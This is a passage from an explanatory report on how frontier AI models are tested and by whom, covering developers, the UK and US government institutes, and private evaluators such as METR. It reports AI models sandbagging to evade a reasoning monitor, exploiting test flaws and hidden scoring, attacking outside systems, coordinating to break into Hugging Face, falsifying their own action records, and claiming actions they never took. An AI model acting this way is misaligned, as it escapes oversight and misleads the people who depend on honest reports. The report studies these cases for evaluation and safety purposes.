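An outside tester may also notice a problem that the developer has missed or not yet fixed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused to help get genetic sequences past screening when its outer filters were off. Versions with full safeguards had always refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every time. OpenAI may already have known about the problem, but the timing suggests that SecureBio's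 warning prompted the fix, which came less than three weeks before release.

These examples support trusting a developer's finding that its own model is dangerous more than a finding that it is not, because a finding of danger usually goes against the company's interests. This rule is imperfect, since a frightening rating also makes the product look powerful.

### The case for self-testing

Developers can test a model sooner than outsiders can, and they can test versions that outsiders rarely see. OpenAI reached its August conclusion about Astra within days of the first results. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release and delivered its final report four days before. UK AISI did not have enough time to complete its tests of how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra when it works as an agent. OpenAI ran several such tests itself and published them in the same card. But the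 developer controls how much time and access outsiders get, so these limits are a reason to give outsiders more of both, not to leave the testing to the company.

Even with full access to its own models, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to underperform in secret. When it told Astra to do badly on purpose on WMDP, the public set of questions on dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide this, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all the deliberate errors of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes that model's scores more trustworthy.

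Developers also know their models well enough to spot when a test has gone wrong. In one OpenAI test, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing that only one would. Staff who analysed the transcripts found that some unfinished versions of Astra had worked out that there was only one from a variable whose name contained "single_true". OpenAI retired the test, partly for that reason. Outsiders can make similar discoveries if they see the transcripts, as METR did when it caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating.

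Keeping a test in-house also means a company has to trust fewer people with hazardous material, such as pathogen data or unknown software flaws. This argument is weaker for biology, because outsiders already hold much of the material. An academic supplied OpenAI's coronavirus data, and SecureBio wrote OpenAI's virology questions. In-house testing also does not guarantee containment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during the company's own hacking tests.

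### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models. They published the results on 27 August. Both companies relaxed some of their outer safeguards to allow the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for scheming, making things up and resistance to manipulation. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4o, for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse.

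Each company was an outside evaluator in the sense that it had not trained the models it tested. But it was also a competitor, which gave it a reason to find faults. It had a reason to be gentle too, because it knew its own models were about to be the subject of a similar report by its rival. Developers have neither motive when they test their own models, and most nonprofits have neither.

The tests may also have favoured the developer that wrote them. A developer builds alignment tests around problems it has seen in its own models, and it may have trained those models to avoid them. Anthropic nonetheless reported that o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. The finding about o3 is fairly credible because it did not make Anthropic's models look better.

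The exercise covered models that were already public, so it could not have delayed a release. It tested how the models behaved, not whether they could help make weapons. "Test by a competitor" is a more accurate label than "independent", which suggests a neutral party, or "internal", which is wrong.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security.

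*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* puts the maximum fine at $1 million for each time a company violates its own framework, and warns that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The law does not require developers to use outside evaluators, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so. A developer that did use outside evaluators could probably comply without revealing how long they had, which version they tested, or whether they agreed with the developer's conclusion.

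New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it probably requires a similar statement about outside evaluators. Readers can check this in the final text of the act.

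## What the British and American government institutes test and publish

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to supply it. Transformer's July 2026 comparison of the two, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, reports that UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers and that no AI company is legally required to listen to CAISI. Both have still tested leading American models before release. UK AISI often publishes its findings on those models under its own name, but every model assessment CAISI has announced since mid-2025 has been of a Chinese model.

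### Mandates, money and agreements

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, 2026). Its mission is to give governments evidence about the safety of frontier AI. In 2024 its priorities were misuse (especially in chemistry, biology and hacking), effects on society, autonomous systems, and the strength of developers' safeguards. The institute also thought the science was too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe, so a reassuring result from UK AISI does not amount to approval.

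By November 2026 CAISI, which is part of NIST, had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, but the centre's model assessments carry the older names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says that the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. UK AISI's mission statement includes no duty to promote a national industry. CAISI's duty to do so is a reason to read its methods closely when it ranks a Chinese model below American ones.

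The American centre, CAISI, has far less money than UK AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives CAISI's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer's figure for CAISI in 2026 is higher, at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year loan. Transformer puts British funding at almost six times as much, or just under $90 million, and reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff.

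CAISI is also less secure politically. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. No statute sets out the centre's duties, but a bill that a House committee considered in June would do so and raise the centre's funding to $20 million.

Both institutes have announced agreements with several developers:

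| Developer | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Voluntary collaboration, described in September 2025 | August 2024, since renegotiated |
| OpenAI | Voluntary collaboration, described in September 2025 | August 2024, since renegotiated |
| Google DeepMind | Partnership, expanded in December 2025 | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | May 2026 |
| xAI | None announced | May 2026 |

CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. The three newer ones are hard to find on NIST's website. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that White House officials told CAISI to take down the announcement of them while the administration completed an executive order on AI. The testing was still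 going on in July, so removing the announcement does not seem to have ended it.

### What UK AISI publishes

A government result can reach the public as a full report, a short post on the institute's website or a paragraph in a developer's system card. A full report usually has enough detail for readers to judge the method. A post gives the main scores and some of the conditions. A paragraph in a system card appears only if the developer includes it, and readers may have no original to compare it with. For example, UK AISI's findings on how well GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring reached readers through OpenAI's system card. The publication Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's cards for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered, but none that CAISI had.

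Most of what UK AISI publishes under its own name takes the form of posts, some of which accompany a longer paper. These are its main results on particular models:

| Date | Models | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | Four leading models | Hacking, chemistry, biology, autonomy, safeguards | Post |
| 19 November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Biology, hacking, software, safeguards | Joint report with the US institute, and post |
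| 18 December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Test before release | Joint evaluation with the US institute, and post |
| 26 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early Opus 4.5 | Alignment | Post |
| 18 December 2025 | Models from two years of testing | *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Full report, and post |
| Early 2026 | Seven language models | Two simulated networks | Post |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking | Post |
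| 27 April 2026 | Recent frontier models | Sabotage of safety research | Post |
| About 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Hacking | Post |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking, compared with closed models | Post |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking | Joint web report with CAISI |
| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Attacks nobody asked for | Post |
| 26 October 2026 | Leading coding agents | Rebuilding biological AI tools | Post |

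The November 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet covers the two institutes' first joint test, which was also the American institute's first evaluation. They compared the model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* gives the main results. Claude completed 90% of the hacking tasks set at non-expert level and 36% of those set at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. It scored below human experts on biological research questions, but beat them in some cases when it could use bioinformatics software. The testers also used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) to obtain answers that the safeguards should have blocked.

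Models have improved quickly since then. In spring 2026, UK AISI tested models on 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks may differ from those used in 2024, so the figures are better evidence that models improved than of how much they improved.

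The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pools two years of such tests to describe how AI abilities are changing, so it supports claims about a trend better than claims about one model. UK AISI also used earlier internal tests in its July 2026 study of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so results it withheld at the time can later be published in aggregate. In May 2026, UK AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks models can complete on its short-task suite had been doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its previous trends.

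These findings depend on how much computing the tester allows. When UK AISI raised its usual limits on AI agents' computing in another 2026 study, the agents' measured ability changed, and so did how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

### A simulated attack on a company

UK AISI's best-known test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to one part of the network and must complete a 32-step attack across four subnetworks and about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The institute records how far a model gets and whether it completes the attack, usually over ten attempts.

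| Model | Published | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1 May 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score close together. If a model succeeds three times in ten, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview therefore means very little, and even the rise from three successes to six could be partly luck. One success is enough to show that a model can complete the attack, so that finding is much firmer.

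In their joint report on Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) noted that four public closed models had completed the attack, the best two in six and seven out of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. This average is more informative than a count of completed attacks because it also includes how far the failed attempts got.

UK AISI saw Mythos Preview complete a 32-step attack on an undefended simulated network in three of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that a model able to do this could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own, if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The result does not show that Mythos Preview can take over corporate networks in general. The simulation has no human defenders or defensive software, a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the designers deliberately built in a route to the end.

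### Behaviour during the tests

UK AISI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra examines what the model does without being asked. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software the target depends on. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, a pre-release version of Astra carried out these attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

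In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, by contrast, Astra had drawn fewer misbehaviour flags than Sol. The security company Socket, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, accepts that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, but argues that this does not show it will stay within its instructions everywhere. That seems right, because a model can stray less often in ordinary coding and more often in a hacking exercise. A reader who relied only on OpenAI's results would not have learned about the problem in the hacking exercise.

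UK AISI had encountered the problem in its own tests two months earlier. The technology blogger Simon Willison quotes the institute's technical paper on the incident. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents made 122 attempts at two of its hacking challenges, and UK AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept its code. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm. Government testers can therefore lose control of an evaluation too, though UK AISI disclosed its failure.

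On 1 October UK AISI described security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. Later that month it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. It also tested whether coding agents could recreate published biological AI tools from limited information, which matters because some developers restrict access to such tools for safety. Its list of posts up to 26 October includes no capability report from that month on a newly released frontier model.

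### What CAISI publishes

CAISI's list of assessments is shorter:

| Date | Models | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Biology, hacking, software, safeguards | Joint report with UK AISI |
| 18 December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Test before release | Joint evaluation with UK AISI |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | General abilities, hacking, censorship | Full report |
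| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, censorship | Short web report |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Evaluation of April 2026 | Announcement on the web |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General abilities, hacking, agent security, safeguards | 21-page report and web summary |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking | Joint web report with UK AISI |

The two assessments of American models date from 2024, before the institute became CAISI. The other five cover Chinese models that anyone could download at the time or soon after. CAISI's mandate to assess foreign systems partly explains this, and ease of access probably does too. For example, CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers without asking the developer, Z.ai, for permission or agreeing to keep anything confidential.

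CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also contains evidence about American models, which CAISI ran for comparison. It used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off, but the models still had the training that makes them refuse some requests.

| Hacking test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
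| ExploitBench | 57.2% | 40.7% | 38.1% | 21.4% |
| CTF-Archive | 65.6% | 70.5% | 48.4% | 39.3% |

These scores come from government-run tests of three American models, although the report's title names only a Chinese model. The top-scoring model varies by test. Mythos Preview leads clearly at turning known browser flaws into attacks, while GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher on competition puzzles.

CAISI's ExploitBench scores are not comparable with the ones Anthropic and OpenAI published. CAISI counts the share of all possible steps that a model completes across 41 flaws, whereas Anthropic counted complete attacks. CAISI also rebuilt the test, which Carnegie Mellon researchers designed, in UK AISI's Inspect software.

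CAISI took some care to treat GLM-5.2 fairly. It used the settings that Z.ai recommends and reproduced the company's results on two benchmarks to check that it had installed the model correctly. It also reported findings in the model's favour, including that no publicly available attack had hijacked it when it worked as an agent. But some of CAISI's tests are private, including a software benchmark on which GLM-5.2 scored far below the best American models, so outsiders can't check whether those tasks are sound.

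Hindustan Times reported that the White House told CAISI in June to stop publishing model assessments while it put the new executive order into effect. CAISI (2026) still published the GLM-5.2 findings on 17 July, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later. Either the instruction had exceptions or officials relaxed it for a few weeks. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November ABC News reported that CAISI was no longer publishing its research and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

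CAISI has continued to publish advice on how to test models. By mid-November NIST had announced guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. On 24 November it released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on uplift trials, and invited comments until 22 February. Neither document assesses a model, so neither is evidence that the American government found a model safe or dangerous.

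### The agreement with Scale AI

In February 2025 the American institute chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to assess models on its behalf. The two would write the tests together, and Scale AI would run them. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, developers of any size could have a model tested once and then decide whether to share the results with government institutes around the world.

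The plan would have saved the government the cost of building all its own testing facilities. But it had a weakness as a source of public evidence, because a developer could keep a bad result private. The planned tests covered mathematics, reasoning and AI coding rather than weapons or hacking. Scale AI could also be selling training data to the companies whose models it tested.

Scale AI promised more details within weeks, but the arrangement seems to have produced no public model assessment. NIST lists none among the centre's announcements up to spring 2026 or in its later news, and CAISI's 2026 reports describe tests that its own staff ran. Scale AI may have tested models privately, as the terms allowed. The 2025 announcement is evidence that the government authorised Scale AI to test models, but it doesn't show that the company tested any particular model.

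### What stays unpublished

OpenAI has said that some findings from government testing remain internal. One reason is that a detailed account of how a model got into a secure system could help an attacker, as could a transcript of good advice on growing a virus. CAISI's agreements also allow for testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies may take part. Developers often supply unreleased models with some or all safeguards removed, and may have commercial reasons to keep the results private. An institute that depends on voluntary access also has a reason not to embarrass the companies that grant it, though UK AISI's report on Astra did include unfavourable findings.

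Much of CAISI's testing is unpublished. In May 2026 it said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. By then CAISI and its predecessor had announced five assessments of named models or groups of models. If the total includes all five, at most one evaluation in eight was public. But CAISI seems to have counted only tests under its agreements with developers. That would exclude its assessments of Chinese models, because it has announced no agreement with a Chinese company. Only the 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 would remain, or at most one evaluation in 20. Both fractions are rough, because CAISI did not define an evaluation and may count several rounds of tests on one model separately.

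Counting published results therefore understates how much testing governments do and overstates the developers' share, though it fairly reflects what outsiders can check. The published results are also unrepresentative. A reader of only CAISI's reports since 2025 would think that it tested Chinese models and used American ones for comparison, but it has agreements to test unreleased models from five American companies.

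Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the tests influence policy. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026, but that the findings apparently had little effect on the decision. Outsiders can't judge whether the findings deserved more weight without seeing them.

The gap is widest in biology. Both institutes have a mandate to test for biological risks, but most of their recent public results concern hacking. UK AISI lists only two posts under "Chem-Bio", both from 26 October 2026 and both about specialised biological AI tools. CAISI's biology test in the GLM-5.2 report measures how often a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. A model that confidently gave bad advice would therefore look as dangerous as one that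 gave good advice. Neither government has published much evidence on whether current American models could help someone make a biological weapon, so readers have to rely mainly on the developers and on private testers such as SecureBio.

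## Nonprofit and commercial evaluators

Outside the government institutes, a few private organisations run most named tests of unreleased models. METR tests autonomy, Apollo Research tests deception, SecureBio tests biology and Irregular tests hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions all four and describes three kinds of outside work. In an independent evaluation, the outside group runs its own tests. In a methodology review, it examines the developer's methods and results. METR did this in 2025 for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, and OpenAI adopted some of its recommendations. In expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own field and answer a survey.

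A phrase like "outside experts assessed the model" could describe any of these, but outsiders measure the score themselves only in an independent evaluation.

### The four main evaluators

METR is a nonprofit funded by donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. Its website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team. Between January 2025 and September 2026, METR published 11 reports on models. It worked with OpenAI or Anthropic on eight of them and tested Chinese models without their developers' involvement for the other three. For some of METR's testing, the only public account is the developer's. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cites METR's testing as consistent with Anthropic's own view that Mythos 5 was well below the company's engineers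 at AI research, but METR lists no report on either model.

Apollo Research is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a commercial one, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). It started in 2023 under a nonprofit's sponsorship, so older articles may describe it differently. Apollo published its own report on OpenAI's o1. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has separate sections on testing by Apollo, UK AISI and a company called Andon Labs.

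SecureBio, a nonprofit, publishes its own reports and also supplies results for system cards. From 2 to 9 April 2026, it had access to two unfinished versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters off. The newer version scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every human expert who had taken it. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously outscored all the experts. Three SecureBio staff members with doctorates also spent about 22 hours questioning the model. When one of them gave it a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched a real study not yet published.

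The model often refused SecureBio's protein design tasks but then supplied part of the answer, sometimes while describing a safer alternative. On one task it said it was refusing in every run and still earned marks. Counting only the refusals would have made the model seem safer than it was. SecureBio did not systematically try to break the safeguards, and said it was unsure whether they would hold against a determined user.

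Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery. Ynetnews' *Meet the gatekeepers of AI* names the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as Irregular's clients. The company publishes some assessments itself, including those of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and others appear in system cards. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. In that time the company runs at least thousands of simulations, too many for people to read in full, on the new model and on an older one for comparison.

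### Other evaluators

Redwood Research, a nonprofit, worked with METR on two investigations at OpenAI in 2026. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, is also listed on METR's staff page, so the two groups' teams are not always separate. Transluce, another nonprofit, tested a version of OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025 and found that the model often claimed to have taken actions it had not.

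When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named Apollo, Vaultis and the security company Dreadnode among its outside assessors. The announcement did not include their findings.

Faculty, a British AI company, helped Anthropic write biology tasks for Claude Opus 4. In January 2026, the consulting firm Accenture agreed to buy Faculty. Scale AI mostly writes tests and ranks models that are already public. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, so a Scale AI test of a Meta model is not fully external.

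### Which evaluators work with which developers

The table gives examples of work since January 2025 on models or systems from four American developers. It leaves out Faculty and Scale AI because they mainly contributed tests.

| Evaluator | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR (autonomy) | o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude 3.7, Mythos 5, Opus 5.5 | Company assessment, 2026 | Company assessment, 2026 |
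| Apollo Research (deception) | o3 | Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 | |
| SecureBio (biology) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | | | |
| Irregular (hacking) | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude 4 and later models | Gemini models | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Redwood Research (agents' behaviour, monitoring) | Two investigations with METR | | | |
| Transluce (truthfulness) | o3 | | | |
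| Andon Labs (behaviour) | | Claude Opus 4.6 | | |
| Vaultis | | | Gemini 3 | |
| Dreadnode (hacking) | | | Gemini 3 | |

Three of the nine names appear under more than one developer and fill 11 of the 17 occupied cells. METR and Irregular each appear under all four developers. A blank cell doesn't prove that no test took place, because developers don't always name their testers and evaluators don't always publish. Beyond these four developers, Amazon has taken part in one of METR's pilot assessments, and xAI has given METR access to models, though METR's list has no evaluation report on an xAI model.

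Among these private evaluators, autonomy testing depends on METR and biology testing on SecureBio. If four companies cite METR to support similar claims about autonomy, those citations are not four independent confirmations. Government testers provide a partial check. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists a biology evaluation by CAISI alongside SecureBio's. More outside evaluators test for deception and hacking, although Irregular does much of the work on hacking.

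### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR made three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon that differ by a factor of more than 20, and it considers none of them robust. For the evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version with fewer restrictions, and access to the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its own agent software and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

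METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. Sol put code into its interim submissions that exposed the hidden tests METR would use to score the final one. The rule for scoring such attempts determined the result:

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
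| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The usual rule of counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol can do, since a model that cheats on a task might also be able to complete it honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids that problem but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, about five and a half years of full-time work, mainly reflects how little evidence remained. Counting cheating as success credits the model with being able to do a task when it has only shown that it can exploit a flaw in the test.

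Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the figure of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The figure of 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, so the two figures could be used selectively to present Sol as either ordinary or alarming. METR also cautioned that the rate of cheating may depend on the prompts and the wording of the task, not only on the model.

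METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Since the time horizon could not settle the question, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI ability and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, under a confidentiality agreement. METR says the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had worked under similar terms when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

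An accurate citation might read: "METR estimated 11.3 hours under its usual scoring but did not consider the figure robust."

### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while running ExploitGym, METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra went to OpenAI's offices to find out what the agents had done. Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them under contract to METR. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and Redwood Research (2026) published the same report on its website. OpenAI wrote a separate report, which the three had not seen before publication.

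OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days, after they questioned how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The three investigators could not read all of this in the time they had, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

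OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. Some received tasks that were impossible because the flaw they were supposed to exploit didn't permit an attack. ExploitGym had included these tasks by accident. Agents looking for a way to cheat noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store, and one of them set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

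The agents also organised themselves. One became a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators randomly sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that originated with it.

The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face during the test mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings that count as proof of success. They didn't trust this method, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each string. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without the attack.

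They also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators assessed contained successful falsification, all of it small-scale. This falsification also limits the investigation, because the transcripts were one of its two main sources.

The investigation was narrow in scope. OpenAI set the dates, and nearly all the transcripts came from the week of the attack. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's planned fixes. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including finding which training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months. The August report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did that week, but it offers little evidence of what in their training led them to do it.

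OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It allowed at most 30 verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the investigators' private report, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their substantive claims. Few evaluators disclose such pressure, but it probably affects others who depend on a developer's invitation.

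### One contractor's tests at three developers

Between late July and mid-August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that models had reached real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Irregular ran the test environments in all three cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that this had happened in six. A configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. In one scenario, the name Irregular invented for a target also belonged to a real website.

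OpenAI (2026) published its account on 4 August, and CTech later reported that the same error had affected Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Irregular attributes the later disclosures to the issue that Anthropic had disclosed first, and traces it to a single test scenario. The accounts differ in part, because Anthropic's three incidents each involved a different scenario, but they agree that the fault lay in the test environment. The number of disclosures therefore reflects how many developers used one contractor more than how often models escape.

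When developers share a contractor, using the same tests can make their models easier to compare, but one setup error can compromise tests at several companies at once. Globes reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told CNBC they were still working with Irregular. CNBC described Irregular as one of a small number of organisations able to carry out advanced hacking tests, which may help explain why they stayed.

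Reports on that summer's incidents often include UK AISI's case, but it had a different cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions in that case, and another company's models took the rest. METR also checked its own tests, and said in a post on its security (METR, 2026) that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

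### METR's move to reviewing companies

In 2025, METR published nine reports on models and two reviews of developers' own safety work. From January to early November 2026, it published two reports on models and nine reviews, investigations or assessments of companies.

The first review of a developer's risk report came in October 2025, when METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR used drafts and other material from the company. This kind of review looks for weaknesses in the developer's reasoning and judges it, so it would be wrong to say that METR tested the model.

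Reviews also need a version number, because someone who cites only a developer's final text may miss faults that a reviewer made the developer correct. In March 2026, METR (2026) published one review of Anthropic's February report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and another of a revised version it received on 3 March. It did the same in May for Anthropic's argument about automated research, and METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first sent it. Even in the updated review, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

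METR has also begun to test the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities. That October, METR reported that one person from METR and one from Redwood had done a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI and had also found new weaknesses.

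The broadest project was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It assessed the risk of AI agents used inside these companies starting to operate outside their developers' control. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) argued that periodically assessing a company is a much more promising way to address risks from misaligned models than assessing one model on the day of its release. The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation supports that argument, because METR concluded that only deep access to OpenAI's internal systems could show whether training was teaching models to hide misbehaviour.

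## Who tests models whose weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders no longer need an invitation to test it. They can download the files, run the model on their own computers and publish what they find. They can also train it further, and so can anyone who wants to misuse it, so a test of the released version covers only part of the danger.

### Open and closed models compared

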